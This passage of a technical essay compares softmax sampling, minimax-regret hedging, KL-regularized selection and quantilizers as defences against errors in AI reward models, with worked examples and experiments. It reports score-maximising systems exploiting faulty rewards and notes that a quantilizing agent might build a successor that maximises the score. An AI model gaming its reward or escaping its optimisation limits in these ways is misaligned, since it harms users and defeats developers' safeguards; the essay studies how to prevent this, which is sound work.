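A selector that can compare the scores of all sixteen candidates has no such memory problem, so limited memory is no reason to use softmax for a single selection. It may be a reason when results depend on the combination of many choices. Icard imagines a driver who passes 35 stop signs on empty roads, with a 10% chance of a patrol officer at each. A ticket costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow that plan, but can reduce the expected cost from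 28.1 to 27.4 by skipping each sign with probability 0.1 instead of always stopping. An AI system that answers many people without a record of its other answers is in a similar position if making the same mistake a thousand times does more than a thousand times the harm of making it once.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, is another kind of random choice, but it starts from the corrected beliefs. The selector draws one possible true utility for each option from its current belief about that option, takes the option with the highest draw, observes the result and updates the belief. In the example with unequal errors, the belief about A has a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and the belief about B has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9. A's draw is higher 18% of the time. For a single choice, this lowers expected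 true utility to 4.5, compared with 4.8 from always taking B.

Thompson sampling can help when the same choice comes up repeatedly and the selector learns from the results. Suppose trying A once reveals its true utility exactly. The trial loses 1.7 utility on average, the difference between the two corrected estimates. But A has a 15% chance of having a true utility above 4.8, and the selector can then switch to A for good. Averaged over all possible results of the trial, the option to switch adds about 0.13 utility per later choice, so the expected gain exceeds the initial loss after 14 more choices. If nobody checks whether the chosen answers were good, the selector learns nothing and never recovers the loss.

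Thompson sampling also becomes less random as evidence accumulates, whereas softmax with a fixed λ stays equally noisy unless the scores change. Icard points out that even for repeated choices, a Bayesian with unlimited computing power could find a plan without randomness that does at least as well. Finding that plan exactly usually takes far too much computation, which is one reason to use a simple random rule.

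### When no belief about the error deserves trust

The main objection to the Bayesian view is that a selector may have no reliable belief from which to calculate b. In the example with unequal errors, B's win depends on the assumed variance of A's error and the prior mean. If the variance of A's error were 4 instead of 9, A would win with a corrected estimate of 5.0. A would also win, by 5.8 to 5.6, if the prior mean were 4 instead of 0. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who run online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection.

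A Bayesian can reply that the belief should include uncertainty about the error too. Suppose the developer thinks the variance of A's error is equally likely to be 1 or 9. A score of 10 is about 290 times as likely if the variance is 9, so the corrected estimate is still 3.1. An extreme score is therefore evidence of a large error. *AISC team report*, a 2023 report from the AI Safety Camp research programme, works through cases where the size of each option's error is random and unknown. In these cases, expected true utility was highest at moderate scores and fell back towards the prior mean at very high ones. A selector with this belief would choose a moderately scored option without any lottery.

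This answer works only if the developer has considered the kind of error that occurs. If A's score is inflated because the reward model gives a large bonus for a certain phrase, a developer who allowed only for random errors averaging zero may never find out. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) argues that Bayesian guarantees usually depend on the truth being among the hypotheses, which is unrealistic for a system much simpler than the world. Checking past estimates against results can correct errors at common scores, but errors at extreme scores remain a concern because those scores are rare.

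Demski also doubts that spreading belief over several candidate utility functions solves the problem, because their average may be another imperfect score. Suppose the correct function has a weight of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6. An option worth 0 by the correct function and 10 by the wrong one averages 6, so it beats an option worth 5 by both. *AISC team report* similarly concludes that a selector that maximises expected utility under an estimated belief is still maximising a proxy, so the original problem recurs, although the team hopes that the gap between the proxy and the correct function is smaller.

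Sometimes the score omits part of what matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true utility is happiness plus beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and only happiness is measurable. Starting from 3 units of each, maximising happiness leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Shrinkage wouldn't help, because the happiness measurements contain no random error and shrinking them all equally leaves their order unchanged. A system can also have consistent preferences and still pursue the wrong thing, so the problem isn't solved by a response Neth considers, that decision theory requires only consistent preferences and not an explicit utility function.

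None of these objections shows that noise is better. Icard notes that the difficulty of forming a prior undermines the Bayesian argument against randomising but doesn't prove that anyone should randomise. If a developer has no belief worth trusting, b is undefined, and the developer has no more reason to assign a high expected utility to a lottery than to the top-scored option. An argument for noise needs another standard for judging selection rules, such as how badly each could turn out.

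## The case for noise as a hedge against the worst error

Suppose a developer has to choose between options A and B and knows only that A's advantage over B in true utility lies somewhere between −4 and 6. Without probabilities for the values in that range, the developer has no expected utility to maximise. Under minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed for such cases in 1951, the developer should randomise.

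Minimax regret selects the lottery whose expected regret, or shortfall from the best option, is smallest in the worst case. Let p be the chance of choosing A. If A is better, it is better by at most 6, and the developer loses that only when the lottery picks B, so expected regret is at most 6(1 − p). If B is better, expected regret is at most 4p. Raising p reduces the first bound and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 6(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 0.6 and a maximum expected regret of 2.4. The maximum is 4 if the developer always chooses A and 6 if the developer always chooses B.

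The economist Charles Manski has developed this rule for planners who assign treatments to a population. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, with two possible treatments. One of them works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the community is certain to save half the people, while giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one. A single patient can't split the risk, and neither can a person who asks an AI system one question. That person gets either A or B and may suffer the full loss of 4 or 6. The cap of 2.4 applies to the average over many draws, so it matters more to a developer whose system answers the same question for thousands of people.

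The hedge can also shrink as results come in. In another of Manski's examples, students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school under the existing curriculum, and a new programme could produce any average from 0 to 4. Minimax regret assigns 32.5% of students to the new programme. Manski then supposes results for the following four years that narrow the bounds, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

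Maximin, which chooses whatever has the highest worst-case utility, is a cautious rule that need not randomise. If B is certain to be worth 5 and A is worth between 1 and 11, A's advantage again runs from −4 to 6, but maximin always takes B, because any chance of getting A reduces the worst case below 5. Manski (2026) points out this difference between the two rules in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

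When the developer has measurements, minimax regret randomises only in some cases. Suppose a test of A and B estimates A's advantage with some random error, and the estimate may also be biased because the test questions differ from the real ones. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports a 2012 result by Jörg Stoye for normally distributed errors. If the possible bias is less than about 1.25 standard errors, minimax regret picks whichever option did better in the test, because the random error already makes the choice unpredictable enough. If the possible bias is larger, it adds randomness. Whether to randomise also depends on how the developer counts regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) averages the square of regret, which gives more weight to large losses, and finds that the best rule then always randomises, however small the possible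 bias.

Without measurements, minimax regret gives probabilities similar to softmax's, but not identical. If the scores put A ahead by g, and the true advantage may differ from g by up to k in either direction, minimax regret selects A with probability ½ + g/(2k) as long as g is below k. In the opening example, g is 1 and k is 5, so it selects A 60% of the time. Softmax with equal base probabilities and λ = 0.4 also selects A 60% of the time. But when the gap in scores reaches 5, A can no longer be the worse option, so minimax regret always selects it, while softmax still selects B 12% of the time. Justifying softmax as a hedge therefore requires a different account of the possible errors.

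### Doubt about one's own utility

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, provide such an account for human choice. They study people who pick the probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ [p(x)u(x) − c(p(x))],

where u is the utility that the person knows about and c is a convex function, so that concentrating probability on one option is costly. Softmax results from the cost c(q) = τq log q. Economists call this an entropy cost, because the costs add up to −τ times the entropy of the lottery, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. For n options, the entropy is log n minus the KL divergence from a uniform base distribution. The total is therefore expected utility minus τ times that divergence, plus a constant, and softmax with λ = 1/τ maximises it.

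The same choices can come from doubt about utility. Suppose that option x is really worth u(x) + ε(x), and the person prepares for the worst values of ε. An imagined opponent, usually called Nature, sees the lottery and chooses ε to minimise

Σ p(x)[u(x) + ε(x)] + Σ φ(ε(x)),

where φ is a price that Nature pays for making ε low. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that every rule based on a cost c matches a rule based on a price φ, and the reverse. For softmax, the price is φ(ε) = τ exp(−ε/τ). Nature reduces ε(x) until the benefit of a further reduction, p(x), equals its price, exp(−ε(x)/τ). This gives ε(x) = −τ log p(x), and substituting it back turns the person's objective into expected utility plus τ times the entropy, plus a constant.

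At τ = 1, an option chosen 73% of the time gets an ε of 0.31, and one chosen 27% of the time gets 1.31. Because the less frequently chosen option is the more underrated one, the objective also describes someone who wants to avoid regret about what they did not choose, as Fudenberg and colleagues note.

The equivalence concerns only the choice probabilities, and we can't infer from these why a person randomises. The same pattern would arise if people found it tiring to choose carefully. There is some evidence, however, that people randomise deliberately. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people choosing from two copies of the same menu at the same time picked a different item from each, and a field study of applicants to German universities with similar results. Whatever people's motives, a developer's reasons for using softmax depend on whether the errors that Nature could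 choose resemble those of a real reward model.

### The errors that softmax selection covers

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, have worked out the set of errors for softmax with any base distribution. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximising expected score minus a KL penalty is equivalent to a game. The selector announces its probabilities, and an imaginary adversary then lowers the scores, paying a price that grows exponentially with each reduction. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replaced the price with an explicit limit. If Δ(x) is the amount by which the score of x exceeds its true utility, the limit is

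Σ p₀(x) exp(λΔ(x)) ≤ 1.

To find the worst error within this limit, write r(x) = p₀(x) exp(λΔ(x)). The limit then requires r to add up to at most 1, and Δ(x) equals (1/λ) log(r(x)/p₀(x)). If the selector uses the probabilities p, the scores overstate its expected true utility by

Σ p(x)Δ(x) = (1/λ) [KL(p‖p₀) − Σ p(x) log(p(x)/r(x))].

The last sum is never negative when r adds up to at most 1, and it is zero when r = p. The overstatement is therefore at most KL(p‖p₀)/λ, which means that a selector using p is guaranteed an expected true utility of at least

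expected score − (1/λ) × KL(p‖p₀).

Softmax selection maximises this expression, so no other rule has a better guarantee against this set of errors. The guarantee equals (1/λ) log Z, where Z is the sum in the softmax denominator.

Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1, the base distribution is uniform and λ = 1. Softmax picks the higher-scored option 73% of the time. The worst allowed error reduces that option's utility by log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, which leaves both at 1.62. The table compares softmax with two other rules.

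| Rule | Expected true utility if the scores are right | Guarantee against the allowed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score selection | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Coin toss | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The figure of 1.31 for top-score selection is 2 − log 2. Errors can approach this limit but not reach it, because the second option would have to become infinitely valuable. With a less extreme error, the higher-scored option is worth 1.4 and the other 2.73, so top-score selection gets 1.4 and softmax gets 1.76.

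Softmax is the maximin choice here because it has the highest worst-case utility, yet it randomises. In Manski's setting, both options can be at their worst at the same time, so mixing them doesn't improve the worst case. The KL limit rules this out, because if one option is worth less than its score, some other option must be worth more than its own score.

### What the temperature assumes

The limit depends on λ and the base distribution, so a developer who sets them also chooses which errors the guarantee covers. Within this limit, an option's score can be too high by at most log(1/p₀(x))/λ. With two equally likely options, that is 6.9 at λ = 0.1, 0.69 at λ = 1 and 0.14 at λ = 5. With more noise (a lower λ), the guarantee covers more errors but is lower. For scores of 2 and 1, it is 1.51 at λ = 0.1 and 1.86 at λ = 5.

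Rare outputs get a larger allowance for overrating than common ones, which suits a reward model that makes its worst mistakes on unusual answers. But the allowance grows slowly with rarity. An output that is 1,000 times rarer may be overrated by only 6.9/λ more, and KL penalties can fail when errors grow faster than that.

Because the exponential function is convex, the limit also implies that the base-weighted average of Δ is at most zero. The guarantee therefore assumes that the model's ordinary outputs are, on average, at least as good as their scores.

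The medicine example breaks this assumption. Answer A, which gives the wrong dose, scores 0.8 too high, and the other two scores are correct. The left side of the limit is then 0.1 exp(0.8λ) + 0.9, which is above 1 for every positive λ, so the assumption fails at every temperature. At λ = 1, the formula guarantees 0.43, but the expected true utility is 0.38. A developer who knew the size of the error could allow for it by lowering the guarantee to 0.32. For the original guarantee to hold at λ = 1, B and C would both have to be worth about 0.15 more than their scores. Above λ = 2.9, no increase in the true worth of B and C would satisfy the limit, because A's term alone is above 1.

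Different accounts of the same rule also imply that it protects against different sets of errors. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. With a uniform base distribution, both give the same probabilities, but the entropy version leaves p₀ out of the limit on the adversary. For the scores 2 and 1, the guaranteed value is then 2.31, higher than either score, because the adversary has to make the options better than they look. Brekelmans and colleagues object that this protects only against pleasant surprises. Including the base distribution subtracts log 2 and gives the more sensible 1.62.

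The theory doesn't favor the KL penalty over other penalties. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove that a broad class of convex penalties can be interpreted as protection against an adversary who changes the rewards, with the choice of penalty setting the limits on those changes. Some of these penalties produce no randomness at all. In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, two options score 1.1 and 0.8, and the best rule under a penalty other than KL always takes the first. A developer would need to know something about the reward model's errors to prefer one penalty over another.

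Eysenbach and Levine also ran experiments with simulated robots. In one task, robots learned to insert a peg in a hole, and the researchers then searched for the most damaging small shift in the hole's position. All the robots coped with small shifts, but only those trained with the entropy bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and none managed larger ones. In another task, robots trained with the bonus learned many routes for pushing a puck and often got around an obstacle the researchers added later. Robots trained without it learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle. The benefit appeared only with fairly large entropy bonuses.

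Both tasks changed the robot's surroundings rather than the accuracy of its reward. Eysenbach and Levine tested errors in the reward separately, using the worst reward function in their set, and the entropy-trained systems did much better. That function is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability. Its expected value is the expected reward plus the entropy, which those systems were trained to maximise. The result confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show how well entropy protects against the mistakes of a real reward model.

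### The order of moves

In all these games, the adversary sees the lottery but not its outcome. Howard Raiffa used this order of moves in a 1961 reply to Daniel Ellsberg, who had observed that people dislike betting on the color of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. Raiffa suggested tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half for every r. The coin removes the uncertainty about the chance of winning, provided nobody can change the balls after seeing how it lands.

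The hedge fails if the adversary can act after seeing the draw. In the opening example, the adversary can then impose a regret of 4 if the lottery picks A and 6 if it picks B. Choosing A with probability 0.6 therefore has an expected regret of 4.8, worse than the 4 from always choosing A. In the softmax example, whichever option is drawn can lose up to 0.69, so softmax guarantees only 1.04, while top-score selection still guarantees 1.31.

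Later economists assumed that people may have different beliefs about the order of moves. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a 2015 model by Kota Saito that allows for different timings of Nature's move. In a 2020 model by Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang, Nature makes one move before the person chooses and another afterwards, so a lottery removes only part of the uncertainty.

A reward model that no longer changes fits Raiffa's assumption, because the draw doesn't affect its errors. The lottery's probabilities don't affect them either, so the adversary in the softmax game is more powerful than such a model. That adversary represents the developer's ignorance about which errors exist. A person who sees which option the system chose before deciding how to act doesn't fit the assumption, because that person can respond to the draw.

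The developer also has to accept the result of the draw. Once the lottery has picked B in the opening example, the largest possible regret is 6. A developer who applied minimax regret again at that point would prefer a new lottery, with a maximum expected regret of 2.4, and would have the same reason to reject an unsatisfactory result from that one. Software can return the first draw, but a committee that reviews each selection may find it harder to accept.

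### Worst cases and expected utility

Protecting against the worst case can lower expected true utility. Suppose that in the opening example every value of A's advantage from −4 to 6 is equally likely. The average advantage is then 1, so always choosing A gives 0.4 more expected true utility than choosing A with probability 0.6. Average regret is 0.8 for always choosing A and 1.2 for the lottery.

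The lottery matches the best fixed choice only under a belief that makes A and B equally good, such as a 40% chance of an advantage of 6 and a 60% chance of one of −4. Average regret is then 2.4 for A, for B and for every lottery between them. Softmax has the same property. Husain and colleagues prove that the best choice under a penalty is also a best choice for the adversary's worst-case scores. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, this is true because the worst error for softmax leaves both options at 1.62, so top-score selection would also get 1.62. Softmax does better only when each rule is judged against its own worst-case errors. Those errors differ between the rules, but a reward model has only one set of errors, whichever rule the developer uses.

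A defender of hedging can reasonably reply that the uniform belief in the first calculation was invented. Manski recommends criteria like minimax regret for people who find no probability distribution credible, and they have no reason to trust the loss of 0.4 over any other figure. But hedging needs assumptions too. Minimax regret uses only the two ends of the range of A's possible advantage. If the low end were −14 instead of −4, the minimax-regret probability of choosing A would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, even if the developer thought such a low value extremely unlikely.

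The range also has to contain the truth. Manski acknowledges that decision theory covers only a list of known possibilities, not those that nobody has thought of. The Bayesian policy has the same weakness.

The case for hedging is stronger when many selections share one error and large total losses are disproportionately bad. In the x-pox case, if each treatment is equally likely to work, every split gives the same expected number of survivors. But an agency that considers the death of the whole community more than twice as bad as the death of half of it should divide the treatments equally, even by Bayesian standards. It cares about how outcomes are distributed across the population, and it can control that distribution directly by assigning exactly half the people to each treatment. Independent draws would come close to an equal split for an AI system with many users, but not for one user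 with one question.

A developer may find it easier to judge how much harm a model's ordinary outputs could do than to list every way its scores could be wrong. The quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scored fraction of those outputs, offers a guarantee based on this judgement about harm.

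## The case for drawing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 for cases where a designer trusts ordinary behaviour more than the score. The designer picks a base distribution, such as the actions people take when they attempt the task, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The system ranks the options by score and keeps the highest-scored ones until their base probabilities add up to q. (If the last option would push the total above q, only the part that fits counts.) It then draws one of the kept options in proportion to its base probability. At q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-scored option that the base distribution can produce.

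In the medicine example, answers A and B have base probabilities of 10% and 30%, so at q = 0.4 they make up exactly the top 40% of the base distribution. The quantilizer returns A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. If A's true utility is 0.2, expected true utility is 0.65, compared with 0.52 for softmax selection at its best λ. But at q = 0.1, A alone makes up the top 10%, so everyone who asks gets the wrong dose.

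### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(x) = û(x) − u(x) be the hidden cost of option x, the amount by which its score overstates its true utility. Taylor's guarantee assumes that this is never negative, so scores can be too high but not too low. Let Q(x) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing x. This is p₀(x)/q for an option that it keeps in full, less for one that it keeps in part, and zero for the rest. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Multiplying Q(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q by c(x) and adding up over the options gives

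Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(x)c(x).

If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is k, the selection's expected hidden cost is at most k/q. Its expected true utility is therefore at least its expected score minus k/q.

Suppose a system has 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000. The top-scored action has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other scores are correct, so k is 1.

| Rule | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
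|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base (q = 1) | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Top-score selection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer gives up 5% of the top score and avoids 99% of the hidden harm. If the faulty action scored 500 instead, top-score selection would never choose it and would do best, with a true utility of 1,000.

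### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under three premises: hidden costs are never negative, their average under the base distribution p₀ is at most k, and the designer knows nothing else about them. Take any selection rule p, and let t be the largest value of p(x)/p₀(x). In the worst case, the option with that ratio carries the whole cost, k/p₀(x), so the rule's expected cost is p(x)k/p₀(x), or tk. No other distribution of costs is worse, because the rule makes no option more than t times as likely as the base distribution does.

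Two rules with the same t therefore have the same worst-case cost, so the one with the higher expected score is better. For a given t, the rule with the highest expected score is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, which gives the top-scored options t times their base probability until the total reaches 1 and gives the rest nothing. A rule that sometimes picks an option with a base probability of zero has no guarantee, because k doesn't limit what that option could cost.

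Taylor's premises hold in the medicine example, unlike those of the softmax guarantee. A's hidden cost of 0.8 gives k = 0.08, so the bound at q = 0.4 is 0.2, which equals the quantilizer's expected cost.

The bound on expected hidden cost depends on the premise that scores are never too low. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the faulty action's hidden cost is 1,000,000 and the lowest-scored action is worth 999,000 more than its score. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is still 1, because the gain offsets most of the loss. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes the underrated action, so its expected hidden cost is 10,000 instead of at most 10.

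Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers other assumptions about errors in the scores. If scores can be too low by at most b, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee. If scores can be too high only by a limited amount but too low by any amount, the best guarantee comes from either top-score selection or copying the base distribution. Quantilizers thus suit tasks where the designer may have overlooked a harm but is unlikely to have overlooked a large benefit.

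### How much each rule can multiply a probability

Under Taylor's premises, the largest ratio p(x)/p₀(x) determines the worst-case harm from any rule. For best-of-N, this ratio is at most N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-N returns an answer x with probability Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the chance that one draw from the base scores no higher than x and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Since F − G is p₀(x), this probability equals p₀(x) times a sum of N terms, each at most 1. For continuous scores, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio as N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the answer's score percentile as a fraction, so only the highest-scoring answers come close to a ratio of N.

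A shorter argument is that best-of-N can return an answer only if it has drawn it, and the chance of drawing x at least once in N attempts is at most N × p₀(x). This argument also covers soft best-of-N at every temperature.

Softmax selection has no such fixed cap. Its ratio is exp(λû(x))/Z, which can approach exp(λR), where R is the range of the scores, if high-scored options are rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the number of draws needed to simulate softmax selection by accepting or rejecting candidates can therefore grow exponentially with R.

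| Rule | Largest possible ratio to the base probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | 10 at q = 0.1 |
| Best-of-N, soft best-of-N | N | 10 at N = 10 |
| Softmax selection | below exp(λR) | 148 at λ = 5, R = 1; about 22,000 at λ = 5, R = 2 |
| Top-score selection | 1/p₀ of the top-scored option | 1,000 for a one-in-a-thousand option |

In the example with 1,000 actions, softmax selection at λ = 0.01 picks the faulty action 1% of the time, like a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If the reward model's error grows so that the faulty action scores 2,000 instead of 1,000, softmax selection picks it more than 99% of the time. The quantilizer still picks it 1% of the time because it uses only the order of the scores, as does best-of-10.

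A quantilizer gets a higher expected score than best-of-N with the same cap. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cap of 10, the expected score is 0.95 for the quantilizer and 0.91 for best-of-10. But best-of-10 has a lower KL divergence from the trusted distribution, 1.40 compared with 2.30. Softmax selection has the highest expected score for a given KL divergence, and the quantilizer has the highest for a given cap, so the better rule depends on which measure better predicts the likely harm.

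Developers can build a quantilizer's cap into ordinary sampling by drawing N candidates and returning one of the m highest-scored at random. Each drawn copy of an answer x has at most a 1/m chance of being returned, and the expected number of copies is N × p₀(x), so the probability of returning x is at most N/m times p₀(x). Drawing 100 candidates and choosing among the top ten gives a cap of 10. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, penalizing best-of-N candidates that are unlikely under the base distribution. The penalty uses a divergence that counts only probability above M times the base, so a quantilizer with q of at least 1/M has zero divergence.

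These caps apply to the worst case, so a rule with a higher cap can still do less harm in practice. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance from the base distribution is not enough to rank methods by their vulnerability to scoring errors. A method may move far from the base distribution toward answers that are scored accurately, or move only slightly and concentrate probability on a faulty answer that was already fairly common.

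### The choice of base distribution

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives an example in which an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. The system scores every setting correctly except the one that makes the trains crash, which it rates highest. The last column of the table below adds hypothetical figures for how often experienced dispatchers choose each setting.

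| Setting | True utility | Score | Uniform base | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 60% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 25% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 14.9% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | 25% | 0.1% |

With the uniform base, the best quantilizer (q = 0.75) causes a crash one time in three and has an expected true utility of 0.53. Softmax selection never does better than a uniform draw, which has an expected true utility of 0.5. With the dispatchers' base, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sends both trains straight 99% of the time and causes a crash 1% of the time, for an expected true utility of 0.89. Softmax selection at λ = 10 does almost as well, with 0.88. The base distribution matters far more here than the choice between the two rules.

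Noise around a uniform base can be dangerous even when every score is correct. Suppose a larger junction has a million possible settings, of which only ten avoid a crash. The ten safe settings score 1 and the others score 0. Top-score selection would always pick a safe setting, but softmax selection at λ = 5 picks one only 0.15% of the time. It makes each safe setting 148 times as likely as each unsafe one, but unsafe settings outnumber safe ones by about 100,000 to one.

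A uniform draw can work if most high-scored options are good. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent first visits every state of a simple environment, then chooses uniformly among the states where it observed a high reward. If a fault inflates a household robot's reward only in the shower, and many other places have a high reward, the robot will probably choose a place where the reward is real.

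Human behaviour is a more natural base for most tasks, and a language model trained on human text can approximate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Critics object that the heap may contain many rotten apples, because people make disastrous mistakes and a model may also imitate fictional villains or make errors that no person would. If such outputs score highly, a quantilizer makes them more common than they are in the base.

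Taylor's bound already allows for this, because disasters in the base distribution raise k. But k is hard to measure when disasters are rare. If reviewers check 10,000 outputs and find no disasters, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's rate could then be as high as 3%.

### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a score that differed from the real goal:

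- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on a hill as quickly as possible, but the score rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the score rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the designer objects to a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and collects points indefinitely.

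People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games respectively. For each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of the games, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. Carey compared these with a network that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learning system that maximised the score.

The score-maximising systems exploited the faulty score in all three environments, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the real goal. But only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

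Hopper, the one clear success, is also weak evidence for the theory. It didn't satisfy the premise that scores are never too low. Only Video Pinball did, and quantilizers didn't help there. The top 1% in Hopper amounts to about 38 games, and the robot made the average movement its network predicted for each joint instead of drawing one at random. An average of several demonstrated movements may be one nobody demonstrated, so the cap on probability ratios doesn't apply to it.

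The closest recent tests involve other rules that limit the ratio. Huang and colleagues tested a rule based on a chi-squared penalty, whose cap grows in proportion to the range of the scores instead of exponentially. They compared it with best-of-N on mathematics and chemistry questions, using 8,192 candidates per question. In one comparison, the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the capped rule raised it by 0.9%, a change within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the capped rule by 12.4%.

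Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant. The capped rule also had an advantage in the comparison, because Huang and colleagues used the best setting of its penalty but did not tune N. The results suggest that a cap helps most when the reward model is poor, as the theory predicts, but they do not show how a quantilizer would have done.

### Many decisions

A small risk per decision can become a large one over many decisions. In the example with 1,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the faulty action 1% of the time. After 69 decisions, it is more likely than not to have taken that action at least once, whereas drawing from the base distribution would take 693 decisions to reach the same probability. If the harm is irreversible, the cap only delays it. The bound on expected total cost still holds when the same action is faulty every time, provided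 the costs add up across decisions.

A sequence of ordinary actions can also amount to a dangerous plan. If a system makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 each time, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution, so the cap on each step barely limits the probability of the whole plan.

One answer is to apply the quantilizer to whole plans, which restores the cap of 10 for the whole plan at q = 0.1. *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the system can still choose one step at a time if it draws each step from the right distribution given the earlier ones. But selection becomes much weaker, equivalent to q = 0.79 at each step when spread evenly over ten steps.

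A capable system might also build a successor or modify itself. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilization rule when it does, so the successor might maximise the score. *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* accepts that this can happen and suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than the designer expects. Taylor's bound also gives some protection, because it applies to the action of building a successor. If people would build a dangerous maximiser once in a million attempts at the task, a quantilizer over whole plans with q = 0.01 would build one at most once in 10,000.

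### Is a quantilizer more than a limit on selection?

A sceptic could say that quantilizers are safer only because they select less strongly. If the base distribution is human behaviour, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is very roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand. *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* offers this comparison but warns against trusting it too far. A task that needs a one-in-a-billion idea would require a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billion times the expected harm of the base distribution.

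This objection is largely right, but a limit on selection can be valuable in itself. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, a score that is wrong about a single outcome can cause catastrophe as optimisation becomes unlimited. They cite quantilizers as a design that limits optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for scores that contain too little information about what people want. A sufficiently capable maximiser of such a score causes a catastrophe, but under certain conditions a sufficiently constrained one improves on current performance.

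For a given cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Its advantage over best-of-N is modest and shrinks as the cap rises. With evenly spread scores and a cap of 100, the expected score is 0.995 for the quantilizer and 0.990 for best-of-N. A developer who already uses best-of-N with a small N and a well-behaved model therefore has most of the protection that a quantilizer provides.

### Setting q

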